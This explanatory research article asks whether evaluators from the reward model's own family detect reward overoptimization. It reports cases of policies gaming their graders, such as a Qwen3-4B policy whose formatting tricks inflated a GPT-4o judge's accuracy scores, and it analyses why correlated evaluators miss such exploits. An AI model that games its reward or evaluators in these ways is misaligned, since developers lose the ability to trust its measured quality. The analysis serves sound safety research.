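# Do evaluators from the reward model's own family catch reward overoptimization?

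## What is reward overoptimization, and what is a sibling evaluator?

Developers improve language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and a second model, called the reward model, scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward overoptimization happens when training keeps raising the score while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Reward hacking is a related term for any behavior that earns reward in ways the designers would not endorse. To catch these problems, developers grade the policy's answers with an evaluator, a model whose grades are not used in training. The evaluator often comes from the same family as the reward model, and sometimes it is the same model.

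Jinyan Su's April 2026 blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* describes a case of the second kind. Su did sixteen training runs, one for each combination of four base models and four reward mixtures. In one run, the policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and all of its reward came from answering questions in the HotpotQA dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. GPT-4o also graded the progress checks, which included 150 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that never appeared in training. The policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5 percent for about 400 steps, then rose to near 95 percent over the next few hundred. None of the other fifteen runs showed a similar jump.

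The shape of that curve made Su suspicious, since a 4B model does not suddenly learn hundreds of obscure facts. Su ran a crude text match to check whether each answer contained the reference answer, or at least its main words. In a snapshot from the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3 percent of the answers, but only 6.7 percent of all answers matched. Su does not explain why the acceptance rate in the snapshot is so far below the 95 percent on the training curve. Before training, GPT-4o accepted 5.3 percent of the answers and 8.0 percent matched, so the policy had learned few if any facts.

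The model had learned a format with headers, bullet points, bold text and invented sections titled "Key context", which appeared in 55 percent of its HotpotQA answers and in at most 13 percent of any other run's. To test whether format alone could affect the judge's decisions, Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers while keeping their content, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. Format may not explain the whole increase, because GPT-4o could have used its own knowledge to add right answers while reformatting, and Su gives no text-match figures for the reformatted versions.

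Grading the same answers again did not help, because repetition exposes random errors and GPT-4o was making the same mistake each time. Over five repeat gradings of the SimpleQA answers, the acceptance rate averaged 33.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.9, and at least 95 percent of answers got the same grade every time.

SimpleQA was a held-out test in the usual sense, because the policy had never trained on its questions. Held-out questions guard against memorized answers, but not against a style of writing that GPT-4o overrates, because that style can inflate the grade on any question GPT-4o scores. Guarding against such a style requires a held-out evaluator, meaning a scorer whose mistakes the policy has had no chance to learn. Su's text match was a crude evaluator of this kind, and it revealed the problem in a single pass.

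Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one, again for both training and evaluation, and reports no reward hacking since. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the first failure came to light only when the curve jumped. A policy that slowly learned to exploit the new prompt's weak spots would produce a smooth, believable curve, since the evaluator would give it high scores too.

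### How a policy optimizes against a reward model

GPT-4o in Su's run was an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. The older kind of reward model outputs a number directly, and developers train it on human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, give the standard recipe. They took a language model, removed the final layer that produces words, and had it output a single score instead. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs with a preferred response and a rejected one. The recipe links scores to preferences through the Bradley-Terry model:

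P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the chance that a labeler prefers A is 50 percent. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73 percent, and if it leads by two, 88 percent. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P over all the pairs. The labels are noisy, and Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The pairs also record only which response won, not why, so a reward model can fit them well by relying on a feature that merely correlates with quality, such as length.

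The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method Su used. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response gets an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO does not need the separate value model that earlier methods needed.

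Both methods carry the outputs away from what the starting policy would have written, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over responses y written by π

π is the optimized policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and π(y) is the probability that π writes response y. If the two are identical, the divergence is zero. If π typically gives its own responses about 7.4 times the probability that π₀ would give them, the divergence is 2, in units called nats. (It is not a true distance, since swapping π and π₀ changes the result, but people treat it as one.) For best-of-n there is a standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand. Best-of-n therefore has to draw enormously more samples to move a little further.

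### The gold-evaluator experiment

Before 2022 the evidence for overoptimization in language models was mostly anecdotal. Measuring it properly requires knowing the policy's true quality at many points during optimization, and human labels for all those points cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human labelers. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the true quality. A model used this way is now called a gold evaluator. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, an older reinforcement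 learning algorithm, and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold curves well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimization first raises the gold score, and β is the rate at which that benefit declines. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula makes the decline more gradual. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using values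 of n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it at values up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and their policies could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall. Gao and colleagues attributed most of β to the policy's outputs moving outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

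They found no comparably clean rule for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their rule, the best gold score a policy can reach grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 between their smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, and their largest, with 300,000, so more labels push the peak back only a little.

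One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues did this to limit overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' runs, though, the penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and noisy labels. They found that a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization by itself also gave up a significant part of the gain. A developer who wants most of the gain still needs some way to find the peak, which is what the evaluator is for.

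The gold evaluator and the proxies in the original experiment were fairly closely related, since all of them started from pretrained models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The gold evaluator was a larger sibling, 2 to 2,000 times the size of the proxies, and also provided their training labels.

I think the falling gold curve shows only that a bigger sibling can detect some overoptimization.

The experiment cannot measure how much the sibling missed, because it treats the gold score as the truth. When the gold evaluator and a proxy overrate the same output, the experiment counts their shared error as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this problem, listing "substantial correlation" between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real training.

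### Degrees of kinship

A sibling evaluator is one that shares a base model, a pretraining run or a model series with the reward model. This definition covers some very different relationships, and looser ties outside it can still matter.

| Evaluator, compared with the reward model | What the two have in common |
|---|---|
| Same weights, another prompt | Everything except the instructions |
| Another checkpoint of the same run | Pretraining, and much of the fine-tuning |
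| Another fine-tuning seed | Pretraining and fine-tuning data, but not the random choices made in fine-tuning |
| Another size in the same series | Much of the pretraining data and the training recipe |
| A later generation of the series | The developer, and an unknown share of data and methods |
| A different base, with the same labels or the same teacher | Whatever errors the labels or the teacher passed on |
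| No known link | Public text, and anything the developers have not disclosed |

Su's run belongs at the very top of the table, or just above it.

Checkpoints of the same judge can differ in what they reward in practice, even when they are only 50 training steps apart. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) saved a 4B judge at intervals during its training and used each version as a reward model. The version from step 300 agreed with their gold evaluator on 82.3 percent of fixed test pairs, compared with 79.2 percent for the version from step 250, yet the earlier version trained the better policy according to the same gold evaluator.

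Coste and colleagues' five reward models illustrate the next row. They share the same training data and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made their models differ more by splitting the human comparisons in half and training separate reward models on each half. They trained policies against the models from one half and evaluated them with the models from the other. The two scores agreed early on and then diverged, with the evaluator's score lower, so this kind of sibling detected some overoptimization. Bai and colleagues still called the test inconclusive, because both sets of models might fail on the same responses. Other experimenters have made their models differ still more by varying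 the pretraining seed.

A sibling evaluator that differs in size from the reward model usually has some other connection to it as well. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the 32B gold evaluator, the reward models (0.6B to 14B) and the policies are all Qwen3 models. The reward models were also trained on the gold evaluator's labels, which gave them a second tie to it. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories that a policy wrote when its gold evaluator scores were highest began with the same line. The study had no human readers to judge whether this made the stories bad. A follow-up check used a 235B Qwen3 judge to compare policies trained with two kinds of reward model. The judge chose the kind that the gold evaluator favored in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

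A reward model and a gold evaluator with different base models can still be related if the reward model is trained on the gold evaluator's outputs. Aouad and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3 reward models on labels from a 70B Llama-based gold evaluator. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator instead of a Qwen3 model because their reward models would be Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges also learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning (distillation). Policies trained against the distilled judges earned high gold scores, but inspection showed that they did so by fooling the gold evaluator. Policies trained against reasoning judges without distillation fooled only their own judge, which the gold scores revealed.

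The difference in outcomes could be due to distillation or to the distilled judges being more accurate. At 8B, the distilled judges agreed with the gold evaluator noticeably more than the other judges did (89.3 against 86.0, where 100 is perfect agreement). At 4B, the gap was under one point (85.9 against 85.1), but the outcomes still differed. This suggests that distillation was the cause, though the evidence covers only two model sizes.

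The last row reads "no known link" because an undisclosed link is hard to rule out when developers rarely disclose their training data and models often learn from one another's outputs. Researchers usually try to avoid such links by using a cross-family evaluator, which comes from a different developer and has a different base model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three.

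People use the word "family" for several rows of this table, and results can differ between rows. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favors a model trained on text written by the judge or a related model. Their score is the judge's excess win rate for that model, relative to the average of two judges. It was 23.6 percent when the judge had written the training text, 19 to 22 percent when a model fine-tuned from the judge's lineage had written it, 8.9 percent when the writer was a model in the same series, and 2.8 percent when the writer was in the same family but a different series.

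These figures come from a single small student model and concern the source of training text, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be between a reward model and an evaluator. The judges in the 2.8 percent condition were also older and weaker, which makes the conditions harder to compare. Even so, the last two conditions both count as "same family", and one showed three times the bias of the other. A report that a same-family evaluator caught reward hacking, or missed it, is hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenters changed the seed, the size, the generation or the labels.

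## When does a second score count as independent evidence?

A sibling's score is useful as a check only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the reward model's. To put a number on this, split each score into parts:

reward model's score = q + c + u

sibling's score = q + c + v

Here q is the output's true quality, and c is the shared error that both models make. The reward model alone makes the private error u, and the sibling alone makes v. Suppose both models overrate long answers by 0.5 points, and the reward model also overrates bullet points by 0.2. For a long answer full of bullet points, c is 0.5, u is 0.2 and v is zero. Subtracting the sibling's score from the reward model's cancels q and c and leaves 0.2, so the comparison reveals the error from bullet points but not the error from length.

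Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a similar split but add a term for errors that depend only on the prompt. For example, a judge might overrate every response to an easy question by the same amount. This inflates the scores but can't change which response to that question is selected. The errors c, u and v cover only what varies between responses, and each averages zero over the responses the policy would ordinarily write.

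### Why optimization finds the errors

Scoring errors that average zero over ordinary outputs are positive on average over outputs selected for their high scores. If a policy writes a hundred equally good answers, the highest-scoring one is the one whose error raises its score the most. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this applies to decisions in general. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

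Picking the option with the highest estimated value tends to overstate its value, and a second estimate corrects this if its errors are independent of the first one's. In Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, a system predicts the value of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Double Q-learning reduces the resulting overestimation by using one estimate to pick the action and another to value it. A later version avoided training a second network by using a lagging copy of the first. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, tested the lagging copy on simulated robots and found the two networks "too similar to make an independent estimation". The overestimation barely changed. Two separately trained networks did better, but some overestimation remained because they learned from the same stored experience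 and from each other's predictions. The lagging copy corresponds to a sibling evaluator from another checkpoint, and the separately trained pair is closer to siblings with different seeds.

Optimization favors outputs that the reward model overrates, so the error correlation that matters is the one on those outputs. According to *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), about half of the winning responses in best-of-64 come from the top 1 percent of the reward model's scores for the prompt. Two scorers could make identical errors in that top 1 percent and unrelated errors elsewhere, and the correlation across all responses would still look low.

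Benchmarks also pool responses to different prompts, which can make a judge look better at choosing between responses than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing a response. Using this judge to pick the best of four responses captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

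### How much of the overstatement a sibling reveals

The question has an exact answer if quality and errors all follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the errors are independent of quality, and the two scorers' total errors have the same variance. Let σ_q² be the variance of quality and σ_e² the variance of each scorer's total error. The correlation between the scorers' errors, ρ, is Var(c) / σ_e², where c is the error they share.

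Gao and colleagues derived the first step for a single reward model. Selecting outputs by their score buys quality and error in proportion to their variances. If selection raises the average score by G, then

true gain = G × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

overstatement = G × σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Adding a sibling takes one more step. By the same rule, the overstatement divides into a fraction ρ of shared error and a fraction 1 − ρ of the reward model's private error. The sibling's score rises with the true gain and with the shared error. It does not rise with the reward model's private error, and the sibling's own private error played no part in the selection, so it still averages zero. Therefore

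reward model's gain − sibling's gain = (1 − ρ) × overstatement

In one example, quality and error each have a variance of 1, the error correlation is 0.8, and the reward model's score rises by 2, which is about what best-of-8 would produce with these variances.

| Source of the rise | Reward model | Sibling (ρ = 0.8) | Evaluator with independent errors (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
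| Error the sibling shares | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Error the sibling does not share | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

A developer who takes the sibling's score as the truth would put the overstatement at 0.2, when it is 1.0.

Scoring more outputs does not help, because a larger sample averages away only the sibling's private error and leaves the 0.8 of shared error. By the same reasoning, a crude evaluator with large errors on individual outputs still gives the right average gain if those errors are unrelated to the reward model's, which is why Su's rough text match was enough.

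In principle, the developer could correct for the two models being related by dividing the gap by 1 − ρ. Here that gives 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.0, which is the correct overstatement. But the result is very sensitive to ρ. A guess of 0.9 would give 2.0, and a guess of 0.6 would give 0.5. Small gaps are also ambiguous. If the reward model made no errors and the sibling used a scale compressed by 10 percent, the readings would again be 2.0 and 1.8.

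If the sibling's errors and the reward model's errors have different variances, the fraction of the overstatement that the sibling reveals is 1 − ρ × (σ_s / σ_e), where σ_s and σ_e are the standard deviations of the sibling's and the reward model's errors. At the same correlation of 0.8, a sibling whose errors are half as large would reveal 60 percent of the overstatement instead of 20 percent. A more accurate sibling can therefore be a better check even if its errors are still strongly correlated with the reward model's.

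### Where the Gaussian picture breaks

In this model the true gain is always positive. Optimization can disappoint, but it can't make outputs worse. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their falling gold scores contradict this, so something else must have been going on in their experiments. Other training runs show the same conflict. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 502. (The two scales are not comparable, but the directions are.)

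That gold evaluator was itself a relative of the reward model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using an exact verifier to measure the true score. It describes 150 steps of training against deliberately weakened versions of that verifier. With one of them, the policy's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while its final score from the weakened verifier was 0.940. Training on the exact verifier instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average, so the policy had room to improve.

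A Gaussian model with fixed variances leaves out the shift to unfamiliar outputs, which Gao and colleagues blamed for most of the decline in their gold scores. Same-family evaluators trained on the reward model's preference pairs share the gaps in its training data, so I expect them to err together with it more often on unfamiliar outputs than on familiar ones, though the formula can't show whether they do.

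Another weak point is the shape of the errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than a Gaussian allows, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with no gain in quality while staying very close to the starting policy in KL divergence. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, but they warn that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

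Gui and colleagues work out how the quality of best-of-n responses changes as n grows when errors are independent of quality. With Gaussian errors, quality keeps improving. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first but eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen response. If the worst responses have the most variable errors, even Gaussian errors can push quality below that of a random choice. On real responses and reward models, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also finds best-of-n safer than training with a KL penalty, because the reward best-of-n can reach grows only as a power of log n.

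Heavy tails would change how useful a sibling's score is. When several heavy-tailed quantities add up to an extreme total, usually one of them is extreme and the rest are ordinary. The sibling's score reveals nearly all of the overstatement if the extreme quantity is the reward model's private error, but almost none if it is the shared error. Developers can't use an error correlation averaged over ordinary outputs to tell which case to expect.

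Errors can also depend on quality. In Su's run the judge gave only 0 or 1, so it could overrate wrong answers but not right ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) relaxes the assumption that error is independent of quality. For the Gaussian case, it proves that optimizing the score still improves true quality, provided quality varies more than the error does. However, the factor of 1 − ρ no longer follows without independence.

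Finally, correlations change during training. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy's. They found that the correlation broke down in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose control, and in language model training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during the training of a legal reasoning model, while the true reward stayed flat and the running correlation between the two hovered near zero.

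The reward model's accuracy can also fall as the policy trains. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1B and a 2.8B reward model began with similar accuracy on a summarization task, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster. The errors that a policy exploits can change too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model that was retrained on data targeting the exploits from an earlier run, but the next policy still hacked it, mostly in different ways. A developer who had measured how far a sibling model shared the old errors would have learned little about whether it shared the new ones.

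Hacking is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracks a small policy over 100 training steps with a judge whose scores were calibrated probabilities of correctness. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. However, the judge faced less pressure than it might have, because the run was short and 57 percent of the answer groups were either all right or all wrong. Those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

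### What silence and an alarm are worth

Developers usually want a yes-or-no verdict from an evaluator rather than an estimate of the overstatement. The evaluator raises an alarm when its score has fallen behind the reward model's by more than some threshold. How much an alarm, or the absence of one, should change a developer's beliefs depends on how often the evaluator misses a hacked policy and how often it flags a clean one.

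Suppose, for illustration, that 200 training runs produced 100 hacked policies and 100 clean ones. A sibling evaluator misses 80 percent of the hacked policies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones. It does not flag 80 hacked policies and 95 clean ones, so an unflagged policy has about a 54 percent chance of being clean. It flags 20 hacked policies and 5 clean ones, so a flagged policy has an 80 percent chance of being hacked. The table compares this evaluator with a hypothetical one that misses 30 percent of hacked policies.

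| Result | Belief before the check | Sibling that misses 80% | Evaluator that misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence: chance the policy is clean | 50% | 54% | 76% |
| Alarm: chance the policy is hacked | 50% | 80% | 93% |

A flag from the sibling is good evidence that a policy is hacked, but a pass is almost no evidence that it is clean. Reducing false alarms widens this difference. If the sibling never flagged a clean policy, a flag would be conclusive, but a pass would still raise the chance that a policy is clean only to 56 percent, because 80 of the 100 hacked policies would still pass. A pass can become informative only if the sibling misses fewer hacked policies, and a high error correlation tends to keep the miss rate high.

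If only one run in ten produces a hacked policy, the sibling's alarm means a 31 percent chance of a hack, which is enough to justify reading the outputs but not to reject the run. When ρ is high, the gap is small, so a developer has to lower the alarm threshold to catch more hacks. This also causes more false alarms, because differences in scale or ordinary noise can produce small gaps too.

### How many evaluators is a panel worth?

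A developer might hope to make up for weak evidence by adding evaluators. Suppose k evaluators have errors of equal variance σ² and an average error correlation of ρ. The error of their average score has variance σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. Fully independent evaluators would need only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

members to do as well, and this is the effective number of evaluators. Two evaluators with an error correlation of 0.8 are worth 2 / 1.8, or about 1.1. Adding more hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1 / ρ, which here is 1.25. The idea is older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

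In the worked example, the sibling counts as only 0.1 of an independent evaluator, so its score adds little information about an output's quality. The variance of that quality is 1 before any scoring and 0.50 once the reward model's score is known. Adding the sibling's score reduces it to 0.47, while adding an evaluator with independent errors instead would reduce it to 0.33.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to judges choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different providers had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

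A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be accurate. On the same benchmark, a majority vote of Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of eleven judges with an effective number of 3.83. The frontier judges made fewer mistakes, but shared more of those they made. The frontier panel is the better choice for someone who needs a capable judge, but when checking a policy that has trained against one of the panel's members, the shared mistakes matter most.

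The effective number also doesn't justify averaging the reward model's score with its sibling's after optimization. In the worked example, that average is 1.9, further from the true gain of 1.0 than the sibling's score alone.

### What the scores alone cannot show

All these calculations need ρ, and ρ depends on the size of the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can work out the shared error from the judges' scores alone, however many judges there are. The proof is short. Take any quantity h that varies from response to response and averages zero. Now suppose that true quality is really q + h instead of q, and that every judge's error is smaller by h. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so h cancels:

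(q + h) + (error − h) = q + error

A panel's scores alone are not enough to determine how much error the judges share. For example, if every judge rewards a confident tone by the same amount, confident answers may really be that much better, or confidence may add nothing and every judge may overrate it equally. The scores would be identical in both cases, and so would every statistic computed from them, including the judges' disagreements and the correlations between their scores. Telling the two cases apart requires either a measure of quality from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors behave.

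Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, much of which averaging would remove anyway. The average of judges who often disagree may therefore be reliable, and close agreement doesn't rule out a large shared mistake. The developer with a reward model and a sibling model can't use their two scores to find ρ, which is needed to correct the gap between them.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage that selection can do. They consider K candidate responses, scored by the average of a panel, with the highest-scoring response winning. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, then on average

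overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

Here b is the panel's average offset for the prompt, and v is the variance of the panel's average error (strictly, a bound on its spread that equals the variance for Gaussian errors). The formula holds because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates, and that maximum grows slowly with K. Choosing by score can also miss the best candidate, but the average loss in quality is at most twice the square-root term, because the winner can outscore a better response only if it has a larger error in its favor.

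The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With v = 1 and no offset, it is 2.0 for 8 candidates and 4.1 for 4,096. The bound is also loose: the overstatement in the worked example, which corresponds to 8 candidates, was 1.0. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with Gaussian errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of its bound.

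Adding judges to the panel lowers v, but errors the judges share limit the reduction. Averaging two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the square-root term by 5 percent, compared with 29 percent if their errors are independent. For a search that reacts to earlier scores, the bound holds only if the errors still average zero and have light tails at every step. Reinforcement learning can break the zero-average condition by moving the policy to outputs that the judges systematically overrate.

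Afrin and Shihab audited small panels of reward models on responses from two small language models. They estimated each judge's error by comparing its score with that of a separate Llama-based reward model. A panel of four judges, two of them DeBERTa models and the others based on Gemma and Mistral, was equivalent to 1.56 independent judges on one language model's responses and 1.49 on the other's. Pairs of sibling DeBERTa models were equivalent to between 1.09 and 1.16 independent judges, which implies error correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. In best-of-32 selection, moving from one judge to four reduced how much the score overstated the chosen response's quality, from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

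These effective numbers may be too low. When the Llama-based model misjudges a response, its mistake enters every judge's estimated error and looks like an error the judges share. If four judges had fully independent errors, and the Llama-based model's errors were independent of theirs and equally large, the audit would find an error correlation of 0.5 and give the panel an effective number of 1.6, close to the figure Afrin and Shihab found. They acknowledge the problem and propose a correction that uses a second measure of quality. In a separate test, two outside reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. If the Llama-based model instead shares a mistake with the panel, subtracting its score hides that mistake and makes the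 judges look more independent than they are.

Hossain and colleagues instead measured errors against the benchmark's reference labels. The errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, about half the figure for the DeBERTa pairs, though one study concerns numerical scores and the other right-or-wrong choices. If both ranges carried over to the (1 − ρ) formula, scoring with a sibling would reveal between about a fifth and nearly two-thirds of the overstatement. Neither range was measured on outputs from a policy trained against one of the judges.

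## How much of the false gain does a sibling reward model see?

To answer this, an experimenter needs to know the full training history of each reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built the whole family themselves. Their experiment is three years old and its reward models are small, but it remains the most direct test.

They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text the model learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

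Some pairs of these models are same-run siblings, which were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The models in other pairs were pretrained separately but are still closely related, because they share an architecture, size, source of web text and fine-tuning data.

Eisenstein and colleagues used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), writing the next reply in a chat with an assistant (HELPFULNESS), and summarizing news articles (XSUM/NLI). The reward models for TL;DR and HELPFULNESS were trained on human preferences, while those for XSUM/NLI score whether the article supports the summary. The researchers optimized against the reward models with best-of-n, using up to 64 responses for TL;DR and 32 for HELPFULNESS, and with reinforcement learning at several KL penalty strengths.

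The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The XL models for TL;DR agreed with the human labels 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A developer comparing benchmark accuracies would have had no reason to prefer one of them as the evaluator.

### The sibling's share of the gap

In the best-of-n test, each reward model picked the response it scored highest out of n responses to a prompt, and the other models scored that pick. On TL;DR at the XL size, all the averages are 0.673 at n = 1, because there is only one response to pick. At n = 64, the picks averaged 2.881 from the models that selected them, 2.631 from same-run siblings, and 2.349 from separately pretrained models.

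The gap is therefore 2.881 − 2.349 = 0.532 when measured with the separately pretrained models, but only 2.881 − 2.631 = 0.250, or 47 percent as large, when measured with the same-run siblings. A developer would have confirmed 89 percent of the reward model's apparent gain using a same-run sibling and 76 percent using a separately pretrained model.

The same calculation works for the other sizes and for HELPFULNESS. The table uses the largest n for each task.

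| Task and size | Selecting model | Same-run siblings | Separately pretrained models | Siblings' share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 1.991 | 1.914 | 1.708 | 27% |
| TL;DR, large | 2.907 | 2.744 | 2.348 | 29% |
| TL;DR, XL | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 47% |
| HELPFULNESS, base | 2.267 | 2.139 | 1.910 | 36% |
| HELPFULNESS, large | 2.291 | 2.134 | 1.962 | 48% |
| HELPFULNESS, XL | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 | 59% |

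None of these scorers is the truth. The last column compares a close relative with a slightly more distant one, and the distant one has blind spots too, since it learned from the same preference pairs. Under the Gaussian assumptions, where a scorer reveals a fraction 1 − ρ of the overstatement, the share in the table is

(1 − ρ_same) / (1 − ρ_separate)

where the two correlations are those of the selecting model's errors with a same-run sibling's and with a separately pretrained model's. If ρ_separate were zero, the table would give the siblings' share of the real overstatement. If it were 0.5, the separately pretrained models would themselves reveal only half of the overstatement, and the 47 percent would shrink to about 24 percent. Nobody measured ρ_separate in this experiment, so the figures in the table are best read as optimistic ones.

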